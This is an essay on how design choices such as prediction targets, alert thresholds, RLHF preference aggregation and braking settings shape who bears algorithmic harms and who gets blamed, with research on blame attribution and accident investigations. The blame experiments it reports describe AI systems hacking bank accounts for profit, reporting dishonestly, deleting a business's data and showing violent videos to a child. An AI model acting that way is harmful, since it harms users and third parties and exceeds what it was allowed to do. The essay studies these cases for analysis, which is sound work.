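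Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those the program selected for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise that share to 46.5 percent, using a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. They also ran a test very close to the one described here, training models on the same records with different targets. Black patients made up about 14 percent of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted total costs, and about 27 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

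An ordinary accuracy check would not have exposed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that models of this type predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. The paper also tests a method for comparing possible targets before building the full system. Records from 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data, were enough to identify which target would produce the least bias. A company that makes the same mistake today therefore has less of an excuse than the original designers.

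*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that the original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical center, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. Illness isn't a perfect target either, since people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. And an insurer planning next year's budget has a good reason to predict costs. The problem arises when a company says that its program "identifies high-risk patients" without saying what they are at risk of. A hospital that was told the program identified "patients likely to run up large bills" would have had a reason to ask which patients it left out.

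### Who bears the errors

Choosing an alert threshold implies a judgment about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, even if the engineers never thought about it that way. Suppose a missed case is *c* times as bad as a false alarm. If a patient's risk is *q*, staying silent has an expected harm of *q* × *c*, and raising an alert has an expected harm of 1 − *q*. The two are equal when *q* = 1/(1 + *c*), so that is where the threshold should be. The company's 5 percent threshold corresponds to a *c* of 19, meaning one missed case counts as much as 19 false alarms. A 3 percent threshold would raise *c* to about 32.

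Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates for programs that predict whether defendants will reoffend. In these estimates, missing a reoffender is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. By the same formula, a ratio of 2.6 gives a threshold of about 28 percent, and a ratio of 15 gives about 6 percent. A defendant with a 15 percent risk would be "low-risk" under the first threshold and "high-risk" under the second.

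Designers also influence which groups bear the errors. Suppose a program screens two groups of 100 people each, with 50 true cases in the first and 20 in the second. In both groups it detects 80 percent of the true cases, and 80 percent of the people it flags are true cases. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. The false-alarm rate is 20 percent in the first group (10 of the 50 people who are not true cases) and 5 percent in the second (4 of 80), so someone who is not a true case is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group.

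A formula shows why this happens. It uses four quantities:

- *p* is the prevalence, the share of the group who are true cases.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the program detects.
- PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of flagged people who are true cases.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who are not cases but whom the program flags anyway.

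In a group of *N* people there are *pN* true cases, and the program correctly flags TPR × *pN* of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which is one wrong flag for every four correct ones when precision is 80 percent. Multiplying these gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who are not cases gives the rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

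The false-alarm rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for the second. If both groups have the same detection rate and precision but different prevalence, their false-alarm rates must differ, unless the program detects no one or raises no false alarms.

Chouldechova used this relationship to explain a dispute over COMPAS, the Northpointe program that a Wisconsin judge consulted when sentencing Eric Loomis. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe answered, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the White defendants reoffended within two years. With rates that far apart, Northpointe couldn't make high-risk ratings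 equally reliable for both races and also equalize the error rates.

The designers of the screening program have other options, each of which makes a different pair of measures equal:

| Equal in both groups | Group with 50 true cases | Group with 20 true cases |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and precision | 40 found, 10 false alarms | 16 found, 4 false alarms |
| Detection and false-alarm rate | 40 found, 10 false alarms | 16 found, 16 false alarms |
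| Precision and false-alarm rate | 10 found, 2 or 3 false alarms | 16 found, 4 false alarms |

The middle option causes 12 more false alarms in the second group and helps nobody. The last one prevents seven or eight false alarms in the first group but misses 30 more true cases. That would be a terrible choice if the program screens for cancer, and perhaps a good one if a flag means a night in jail. Better data could improve all these numbers, so the options in the table aren't the only ones possible. But a company that reports only that its program is "equally accurate for both groups" has chosen the first row without mentioning the false alarms.

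### How training adds up people's preferences

Companies train chatbots partly by showing people two responses and asking which is better. People disagree, so the company needs a way to combine their answers. Scholars of *social choice theory*, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision, have shown for centuries that the method used can determine which option wins.

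Suppose 51 people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 49 people rank them B, C, A. A wins a majority vote against either rival, 51 to 49. The *Borda count* gives two points to each person's first choice, one to the second and none to the last. A gets 51 × 2 = 102 points, B gets 51 × 1 + 49 × 2 = 149, and C gets 49, so B wins. Either result is defensible, because a majority ranks A first but everyone else ranks it last, while nobody ranks B last.

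The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a second model, the reward model, scores each response, and developers train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. They fit the reward model to people's choices between responses, assuming that the chance of someone preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that these scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count.

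The proof relies on the fact that, under the best-fitting scores, each response's predicted average win rate against its rivals equals its actual one. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the response with the highest actual average gets the highest score. Here A won 51 percent of comparisons against each rival. B won 49 percent against A and 100 percent against C, an average of 74.5 percent, so B gets the highest score. The best-fitting scores imply that about 67 percent of people prefer B to A, when only 49 percent do.

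The result also depends on which responses the company chooses to compare. Without C, A would have won 51 to 49. C could not have won, since everyone prefers B to C, but including it changed the winner. Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 51 people who like A falsely ranked C above B, A would win with 102 points to C's 100 and B's 98.

The method also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers, most of whom are well off. The well-off customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. This spares most users a minor annoyance, but a few may never find out how they could afford college.

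The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons drawn evenly from all possible pairs, answers pooled without regard to who gave them, and a reward model that can give any response any score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces the result in a slightly simpler form. Other recent work shows what happens when the assumptions fail.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that companies usually ask only one person about each pair of responses. Each comparison then has a clear winner, and the reward model ranks responses by their number of wins, which is known as the Copeland rule. This rule picks any response that beats all the others, as A does in a majority vote, but a single rater may not agree with the majority. If a different random person judged each pair in the example, B would come first 49 percent of the time and A 26 percent,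 with a three-way tie otherwise. Xiao and colleagues suggest having several people judge each pair and training on the majority's verdict. That would pick A if all 100 people judged every pair, but the split between A and B is so close that a handful of raters would favour A only slightly more than half the time.

Companies also usually keep the trained chatbot close to the model they started with. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that under this constraint, RLHF can leave people far less satisfied on average than the best achievable model would. The size of this gap depends on how the company samples the pairs of responses people compare. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, has a much better worst-case guarantee. But no method can eliminate the loss entirely, because choosing between two responses reveals too little about how much the choice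 matters to the person choosing.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) write that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) "largely sidesteps" the question of how to combine people's preferences. They analyse several replacements. One follows the wishes of a randomly chosen person, so nobody gains by lying about what they want. Another maximises total welfare but limits how much any person or group can lose.

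The Borda result therefore does not describe every chatbot on the market. It is easier to defend the more general claim that any way of turning conflicting answers into one model favours some people's preferences over others'. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that these training methods "are not value-neutral optimization procedures". A company that says its model "learned from human preferences" has told the public where the data came from, but not how it handled disagreements between people.

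### A "mutant algorithm" and a vaccine formula

Two cases from 2020 show officials blaming an algorithm for rules that people had written. Neither involved machine learning.

When the pandemic closed England's schools, the government cancelled the summer exams. Teachers submitted a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, worried that the predictions were too generous, and the education secretary had directed it to keep the national spread of grades close to earlier years. For larger classes, Ofqual's formula therefore ignored the predicted grades and based grades on the ranking and the school's past results, adjusted for the pupils' earlier exam results. A brilliant pupil at a school that had rarely produced a top grade was unlikely to get one. In very small classes the teachers' predictions stood, which helped private schools because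 they had more such classes.

Nearly 40 percent of A-level grades came out lower than teachers had predicted. After days of protest, the government let pupils have their teachers' grades if those were higher. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, then told a group of pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. But the formula did what Ofqual designed it to do, which was to limit grade inflation, an aim set by a minister. Ofqual could defend that aim because inflated grades are unfair to pupils in other years, but Johnson's phrase let him avoid defending it.

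That December, Stanford's hospitals had about 5,000 doses of the first Covid vaccine for their staff. Their plan gave early doses to only seven of more than 1,300 residents, the junior doctors who treat many of the patients. When residents protested, a Stanford director told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work right". The algorithm was a simple formula that gave staff points for things like age and the infection rate in their job and department. Residents were mostly young, and they had no fixed department to enter because they rotate between departments. Assigning them to the wards where they were working would have raised many of their scores without changing anything else.

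"Didn't work right" is a fairer description than "mutant", because nobody at Stanford seems to have wanted to leave the residents out. But the formula handled the data correctly, and the mistake was in the rule. Anyone who counted the residents on the list before its release could have caught the mistake. Stanford's leaders apologised and promised to revise the plan.

### What AI companies publish about their own choices

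The makers of the leading chatbots are more open than Johnson was about having made choices. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company writes these rules for its models. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI also rejects the idea that a smart enough model could work out the right behaviour from an instruction to be "helpful and safe". It writes that deciding what those words mean is "inherently value-laden".

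Some of the choices are easy to see and argue with because OpenAI wrote them down. One of the three goals at the start of the Spec is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", which is partly a business interest. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and counts it as a violation if the model first asks the user to justify the business ethically.

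In Claude's current constitution, Anthropic acknowledges that it works under competition and time pressure but takes full responsibility for its actions. It also writes that letting a trait develop from the data by default, rather than deliberately training it, is a choice for which it is responsible. This rejects the description of an AI as a mere process unusually directly, but it is a moral statement and doesn't commit the company to paying anyone whom Claude harms.

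Both documents describe the intended behaviour more fully than how the companies produce it. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and leaves out the training recipe because it may change when the desired behaviour doesn't. Anthropic explains in outline that Claude learns from documents, examples of good behaviour and reinforcement learning, and that the company uses the constitution to help create and grade the training material. Neither document states who compared the responses, how many people judged each pair, how the company combined their answers, or how much weight safety had against helpfulness in the final score.

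Those omissions matter because two companies could adopt the same document and train models that behave differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness ratings rated the harmful answer higher 3.7 percent of the time, and the one trained only on helpfulness ratings did so 52.4 percent of the time. Combining the two sets of ratings gave 25.1 percent. A more cautious method of scoring the same combined ratings lowered this to 13.4 percent and made the model only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. An instruction to be both helpful and harmless may rule out using only one set of ratings, but it allows either method of scoring the combined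 set.

A written order of priorities doesn't solve this by itself. Anthropic's constitution generally puts safety ahead of helpfulness but asks Claude to weigh them together rather than rank them strictly. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each principle in a constitution as a voter. They build on *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge and colleagues, 2024), which showed that a simple reward model can score one response above another that every voter prefers. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that some more complex reward models can fail in the same way. A response could be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still score higher.

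This happens because a limited reward model can't fit every comparison, so it fits the most common and most lopsided ones better than the rest. Hollender and Kraiczy found that an evenly spread set of comparisons prevents the failure in an idealised case. Their proof shows that the choice of comparison data, which companies rarely publish, can override the written principles. Because their models are far simpler than the ones companies use, the proof doesn't establish that Claude or ChatGPT has this flaw.

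OpenAI admits that training sometimes teaches behaviour that contradicts its Model Spec, and it has released tests that measure how well its models comply. Companies also have some good reasons not to publish their full training methods, because competitors would copy them and attackers could search them for weaknesses. But a company could say how it handles disagreement between raters without revealing much of value. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a biased answer reflects a rule the company chose, a method it never thought about, or a mistake.

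### Choices that are arbitrary or unavoidable

Designers might object that this overstates the moral significance of ordinary engineering. They have to pick some threshold and some way of combining answers, and often no option is clearly best, so it seems unfair to call every such choice a value judgment.

They are right about some choices. Engineers usually start training from random numbers, and two runs that differ only in those numbers can produce equally accurate programs that rate some patients differently. By the test, the starting numbers matter to those patients. But the engineers had no idea whom each set would favour and no reason to prefer one. After a positive result, we therefore also need to ask whether the designers could have known who would gain, or given a reason for choosing one option over another. If not, the patient was unlucky, though the engineers could reduce the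 role of luck by averaging several runs.

An arbitrary choice can become harder to defend when it is repeated. If a share-buying program settles ties alphabetically, it does little harm the first time. After ten thousand ties, it has consistently favored companies whose names come early in the alphabet, and a designer who knows this could switch to a random draw.

Designers may have to make a choice without having to pick a particular option. Northpointe could not have made its program equally precise for both races and also equalised the error rates, so nobody can blame it for failing to do both. But it could decide which kind of equality to give up, and it owed defendants a reason for that decision. A company also has to combine its raters' answers somehow, but nothing forces it to use the standard method.

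Engineers cannot always avoid such decisions by adopting a rule that nobody would dispute. At a meeting in 2016, a young scientist asked Vinton Cerf what a self-driving car should do if it had to either hit a child or swerve and endanger its passengers. Cerf replied that programmers need only tell the car "not to hit anything". Abbany (2016), in *Software code is not ethically neutral*, objected that this instruction is itself a philosophy, and that programmers make decisions based on their view of the world as soon as they begin to type. The second claim goes too far, since much of what programmers type does not affect who gains or loses. But Cerf's rule gives no guidance when the car is bound to hit something, and if the engineers add nothing to it, their settings for braking and steering will determine who gets hurt.

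## Does the description change whom people blame?

When a company says only that its program "outputs a score", listeners may still blame the people who chose the threshold. Psychologists test the effect of such descriptions by giving participants different accounts of a harm and asking who was responsible. They often report the result as *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

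### Changing the wording

Grammar can affect blame even when no machine is involved. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an experiment by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky about an accident at a dinner table. Some participants read that Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" and ignited the tablecloth. Others read a process description, in which "the candle toppled" and the tablecloth ignited. The first group blamed her more and held her liable for more money, and another team later replicated the result.

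Descriptions of AI as an agent go further by presenting the machine, instead of a person, as the one acting. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even the phrase "ChatGPT says" may lead readers to assume that something is acting intentionally.

In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait for $432,500 and announced that it "was created by an artificial intelligence", though an art collective had selected and printed the image, apparently using code that a 19-year-old programmer had put online. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of such language in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*. They gave about 320 people a similar story that described the AI either as a tool used by an artist or as an artist itself. People who read the second version assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created its learning algorithm,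 and less to the artist who had trained and used it. The reported statistics imply shifts of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and the way participants divided fines and prize money changed in the same direction.

So people blamed the algorithm's designer more, and the person who used it less, when the AI was described as an agent. But the two stories also differed in how independently the AI behaved, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the language from that of the behaviour.

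Petersen and Almor described the same events in two ways. They had 122 American students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold, after which one person died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other version, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The students then rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

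Petersen and Almor conclude that agent wording makes people hold the company less responsible. Yet the company's average responsibility rating was higher with agent wording (72) than without it (69), and the AI's was almost the same (50 and 49). The drop appears only in a statistical model that also accounts for each student's experience with AI (*p* = 0.036). Using such a model was reasonable because many students answered exactly 0, 50 or 100, which makes averages a poor guide. But since the averages don't show the drop, the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Also, only the agent version called the advice an error, so the two versions differed in more than grammar.

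The largest test, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found no effect on whom people held responsible. In it, 718 people ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility before and after reading seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some read a version that often described the AI in human terms, and others read a plainer one. The rankings were six to seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had the modest effect the researchers were looking for.

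That result is less decisive than it sounds. The human-like language was in the background reading, and everyone then read the same accounts of harm. Another 97 people read alarming articles about AI, which clearly worsened their opinion of AI's impact on society but had little effect on how they ranked users and developers. The experiment therefore did not show that reading material could change those rankings at all.

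The plainer texts were not pure process descriptions either. One explained that companies use recommendation systems to influence what people buy, so it still presented the companies as responsible for something. A press office that wanted to avoid blame would leave the company out, as "the candle toppled" leaves out Mrs Smith. The candle experiment gives some reason to think this would reduce blame. Researchers could test this by giving people the hospital case with and without the sentence "the company set the alert at 5 percent" and asking how much the company was to blame. None of these experiments tested a builder's own account of its system in this way.

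### Giving the machine a mind

Describing an AI as an agent, such as by saying it "went rogue", might shift blame by making it seem to have a mind. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested this with 163 people who read about an AI that had distributed vaccines unfairly or censored important news. Some read that the AI was a tall 30-year-old called Tay who enjoyed hiking and had a dog. These details raised the AI's fault rating from 2.4 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. They did not lower the company's rating, which rose slightly from 5.6 to 6.0, though that change could have been chance.

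In another of Joo's experiments, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. This time they had to divide 100 percent of the responsibility among five parties. When the AI was described as "Tony", who played the guitar, its share rose from 5.8 to 10.2 percent and the company's fell from 29.5 to 23.2 percent (*d* = 0.34).

The company received less blame here, but the shares had to add up to 100, so any blame the AI gained had to come from someone else. The evidence is also thin, because Joo had not predicted which party would lose blame, and the drop in the company's share was statistically significant only because the test looked for a change in one direction. Even with Tony in the story, people held the company more than twice as responsible as the AI.

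A fixed total is realistic for American juries, which often divide fault by percentage. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The cases included a voice-cloning scam and an AI that deleted a business's data. Thirty-six percent of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Those who thought the AI systems they used every day had more of a mind were hardly more likely to do so, which suggests that people can blame a machine without thinking it has much of a mind.

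Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and had them divide the fault again. One juror's answers changed like this:

| Party | With the AI as an option | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 25% |
| Company | 40% | 30% |
| User | 35% | 45% |
| AI | 15% | – |

The company benefited, although it had deployed the AI. If a court deducted the victim's share from the damages, the victim would lose 25 percent of the money instead of 10.

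This juror was an extreme case, but 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73 percent) moved at least some of its share to the user or the victim. Many of those jurors had simply scaled up everyone's share in proportion. After allowing for this, 26 of 95 verdicts (27 percent) still shifted extra fault to the user or the victim. Blaming the AI can thus help its owner even when the law doesn't treat the AI as a defendant. It is harder to say how often this would happen in a real trial, since these jurors read a paragraph at home, didn't deliberate with anyone, and didn't make anyone pay damages.

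### Changing who was in control

People react more consistently when the facts change. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) includes a story in which an AI makes money by hacking into bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only told the AI to make money, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74.

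Carro and Lagnado then added a developer to the story, who either released the AI knowing it could attack banks or never ran the security tests that might have revealed the danger. The developer's blame was about 80 in both versions. Adding the developer made people blame the user less but barely changed how much they blamed the AI. So a designer can't count on an autonomous system to draw blame away, at least when people know what the designer did wrong.

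In a further experiment, the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Participants rated the user's blame at 28, compared with 50 in the earlier experiment, although the user had again asked only for money. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility across the parts of the machine. The two experiments used different groups of participants, and the later one didn't ask about a developer. Still, this is some of the best evidence that a detailed account of a mechanism can draw attention away from the person who started it.

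*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports the same shift of responsibility from person to machine. About 300 people read about a legal decision made with varying amounts of help from an AI. As the AI's role grew, ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and ratings of the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. Participants were arguably right to hold the human less responsible, because someone who decides less has less control. A company could exploit this reaction by exaggerating how much its AI decides.

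Playing down an AI's independence may instead increase the blame placed on its operator. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 1,801 people judged a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants assigned a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI than when it was a person (*d* from 0.24 to 0.71). They saw the AI as less autonomous, which accounted for at least part of the difference.

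Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance, so they had more freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They also compared only the two teammates, so their results don't show how much people would have blamed the AI's makers. But describing an AI as a process encourages the same belief, that the machine merely does what it must. If people then look for someone who could have acted differently, they may think of the loan officer or the nurse before an engineer.

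*In the loop, out of sync* reports two experiments, with 780 people, that used a case very similar to the death in the emergency department. An AI triage system gives a patient the wrong priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the system, a nurse, the hospital IT staff who designed the system, and the hospital board that commissioned it.

In the first experiment, the nurse either had to approve every rating, could step in when necessary, or had no role once the system was running. Participants gave nearly identical ratings under the first two arrangements, although regulators and scholars consider the difference important. Removing the nurse had a very large effect on participants' ratings of her (*d* above 1.39) and a substantial effect on their ratings of the IT staff and the board (*d* above 0.73), but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

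The second experiment also varied the quality of the design. In the better version, the system responded to the considerations that the people in charge would find decisive, and its behaviour could be traced to someone who understood it. When the design failed these requirements, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but did not blame the nurse less. The effects were small, accounting for roughly 2 and 3 percent of the variation in ratings.

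These participants held designers responsible for a bad design because the story told them about it, which a process description does not do. The questionnaire also reminded them of the IT staff and the board, which a short news report might not do. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, whose participants never blamed property more than its owner, raises a similar worry about its own method. When people can judge only one party, they may take the chance to blame it.

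### Feeling responsible

Other people assign blame after a harm, but a person's own sense of responsibility can influence whether the harm happens. A person can also feel more or less responsible than others consider them. *Owning what one did not make* distinguishes a user's feeling of having to answer for a work from the user's actual duties and from the blame an audience assigns.

The psychologist Albert Bandura described several ways people avoid condemning themselves for harmful acts. One is *displacement of responsibility*, where they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes, like a soldier who says he was following orders. Bandura also observed that people in authority often avoid learning how their subordinates get results, and that sentences that don't say who acted can make a harmful act look like the work of nameless forces. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns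 that users of AI may similarly excuse harm by telling themselves that "the system decided". But an AI doesn't command its user as an officer commands a soldier, so extending Bandura's idea to AI needs its own evidence.

Some evidence comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). Participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the numbers themselves, compared with about 75 percent when they had to write explicit rules for a machine that would report for them. Others gave the machine only a general goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, and more than 84 percent of them cheated. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, also found that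 people cheated more when they chose examples for the machine to learn from. These effects held whether or not people had a choice about delegating.

A rule to report a six whenever the die shows a one is plainly an instruction to lie, but someone who asks for profit can get the same money without writing the lie down. This fits Bandura's account of bosses who prefer not to know, though participants may also have cheated more because setting a goal takes less effort than writing a dishonest rule. They stood to gain only small sums and risked no punishment, so the percentages would probably differ for a tax return.

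In the bank-hacking experiment, observers blamed the user who had only asked for money much less than the one who had ordered the crime. This is some evidence that giving a machine a vague goal reduces the blame a person gets from others. But the user who asked for money may not have expected a crime, and observers might be harsher towards someone who asked for profit knowing that the machine would cheat.

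In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) directly measured how responsible people felt. They had 274 people watch videos from a delivery drone and choose an action whenever it got into trouble. An AI greyed out the options it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one. In the last of the ten situations, the drone crashed whatever people chose. Those with one option felt much less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The number of options accounted for about a third of the variation in people's answers.

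People with one option were right to feel less responsible, since they could only approve the AI's choice or do nothing. But participants did not hold the developer any more responsible in that condition than in the others, even though the developer had designed a system that left them no real choice. Faas and colleagues report in their abstract that how responsible participants held the AI did not change either, but in their analysis they report a difference between one option and six.

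Working with an AI doesn't always make people feel less responsible. In three of the experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, some or all participants imagined they were the bank employee, and those participants took 7 to 10 points more responsibility when their teammate was an AI. Joo cites an experiment by Dong and Bocian with the opposite pattern, in which people working with an AI took responsibility for good outcomes but held the AI responsible for bad ones. Accepting responsibility for an imaginary loan has no consequences, so the bank experiments may overstate how readily employees would accept it with their jobs at stake.

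None of these experiments asked engineers how responsible they felt for a system they had built. The participants who set a goal or chose training examples in the die-rolling task were closest to engineers, because designers of learning systems do both. If engineers react the same way, a team that would never write a rule to show teenagers upsetting videos might still tell a program to maximise viewing time. If the program then showed teenagers those videos, the team might feel that it had not chosen that outcome.

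## What accident investigations found about designers and operators

People in blame experiments know only what the researchers tell them. Accident investigators can examine the software, the recordings and the company's rules, but this often takes years. By then the public may have decided whom to blame, often whoever was closest to the machine.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who serves as a moral crumple zone takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

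### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

In March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were clearing a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor. As its designers had planned, the reactor shut down and a valve opened to release pressure. But the valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor and had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

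Two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission agreed that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", though it also found problems throughout the plant's management. Elish lists others who had some control: designers who had left vital readings out of the control room, managers who had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe, and regulators who had neglected valve maintenance. Those were human errors too, but she observes that "human error" generally means the operator's mistakes, not the designer's.

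Her other case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. In normal flight, the computers of an Airbus A330 override any command that would stall the plane, meaning that its wings would lose lift. When ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the stall protection shut off. A junior pilot pulled the nose up and stalled the plane, when he needed to push the nose down.

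The design made the mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose rose too steeply, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning resumed.

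Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information and time to recover, but she argues that the system had prepared them badly. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated planes. A newspaper had praised an earlier Airbus as smart enough to protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Under the certification rules, an autopilot worked correctly as long as it gave the pilot the specified time to take over, so after that only the pilot could be said to have failed.

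The official report on the 2009 Air France crash focused mainly on the pilots, while prosecutors pointed to poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). A court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023, finding some "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that an appeals court convicted both companies of corporate manslaughter in May 2026 and held them "solely and entirely responsible". Both said they would appeal.

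"Solely" is wrong about causes, since the crew's handling of the plane was plainly one of them, but it is easier to defend as a judgment about blame. The pilots had a little over four minutes to act, whereas the companies had known about the icing problem before the flight and had time to address it.

### Uber's test car

On a March night in 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was at the wheel. Early headlines described the car as the agent, such as "Self-Driving Uber Car Kills Pedestrian in Arizona". Then a video came out showing Vasquez looking down at her lap. Elish recounts that the coverage quickly turned to Vasquez, and that the local police chief said Uber would likely not be at fault.

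In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had done. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again and later a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her movements, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. Uber had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

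The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It gave the driver no alert during that second. The engineers had also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared. If braking at that limit couldn't prevent a crash, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. Vasquez got the alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

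The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when it predicted the collision, travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 miles per hour). The deceleration needed to stop within a given distance is the speed squared divided by twice the distance:

19.3² / (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 m/s²

Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. At that rate, it could in theory have just barely stopped in time, though real brakes need a moment to reach full force. Uber's limit on braking made stopping in time impossible, and the one-second delay used up most of the time in which braking could have reduced the impact.

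The Volvo also had its own automatic braking, which Uber had switched off because Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 tests, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. Uber later solved the interference by changing the frequency of its radars.

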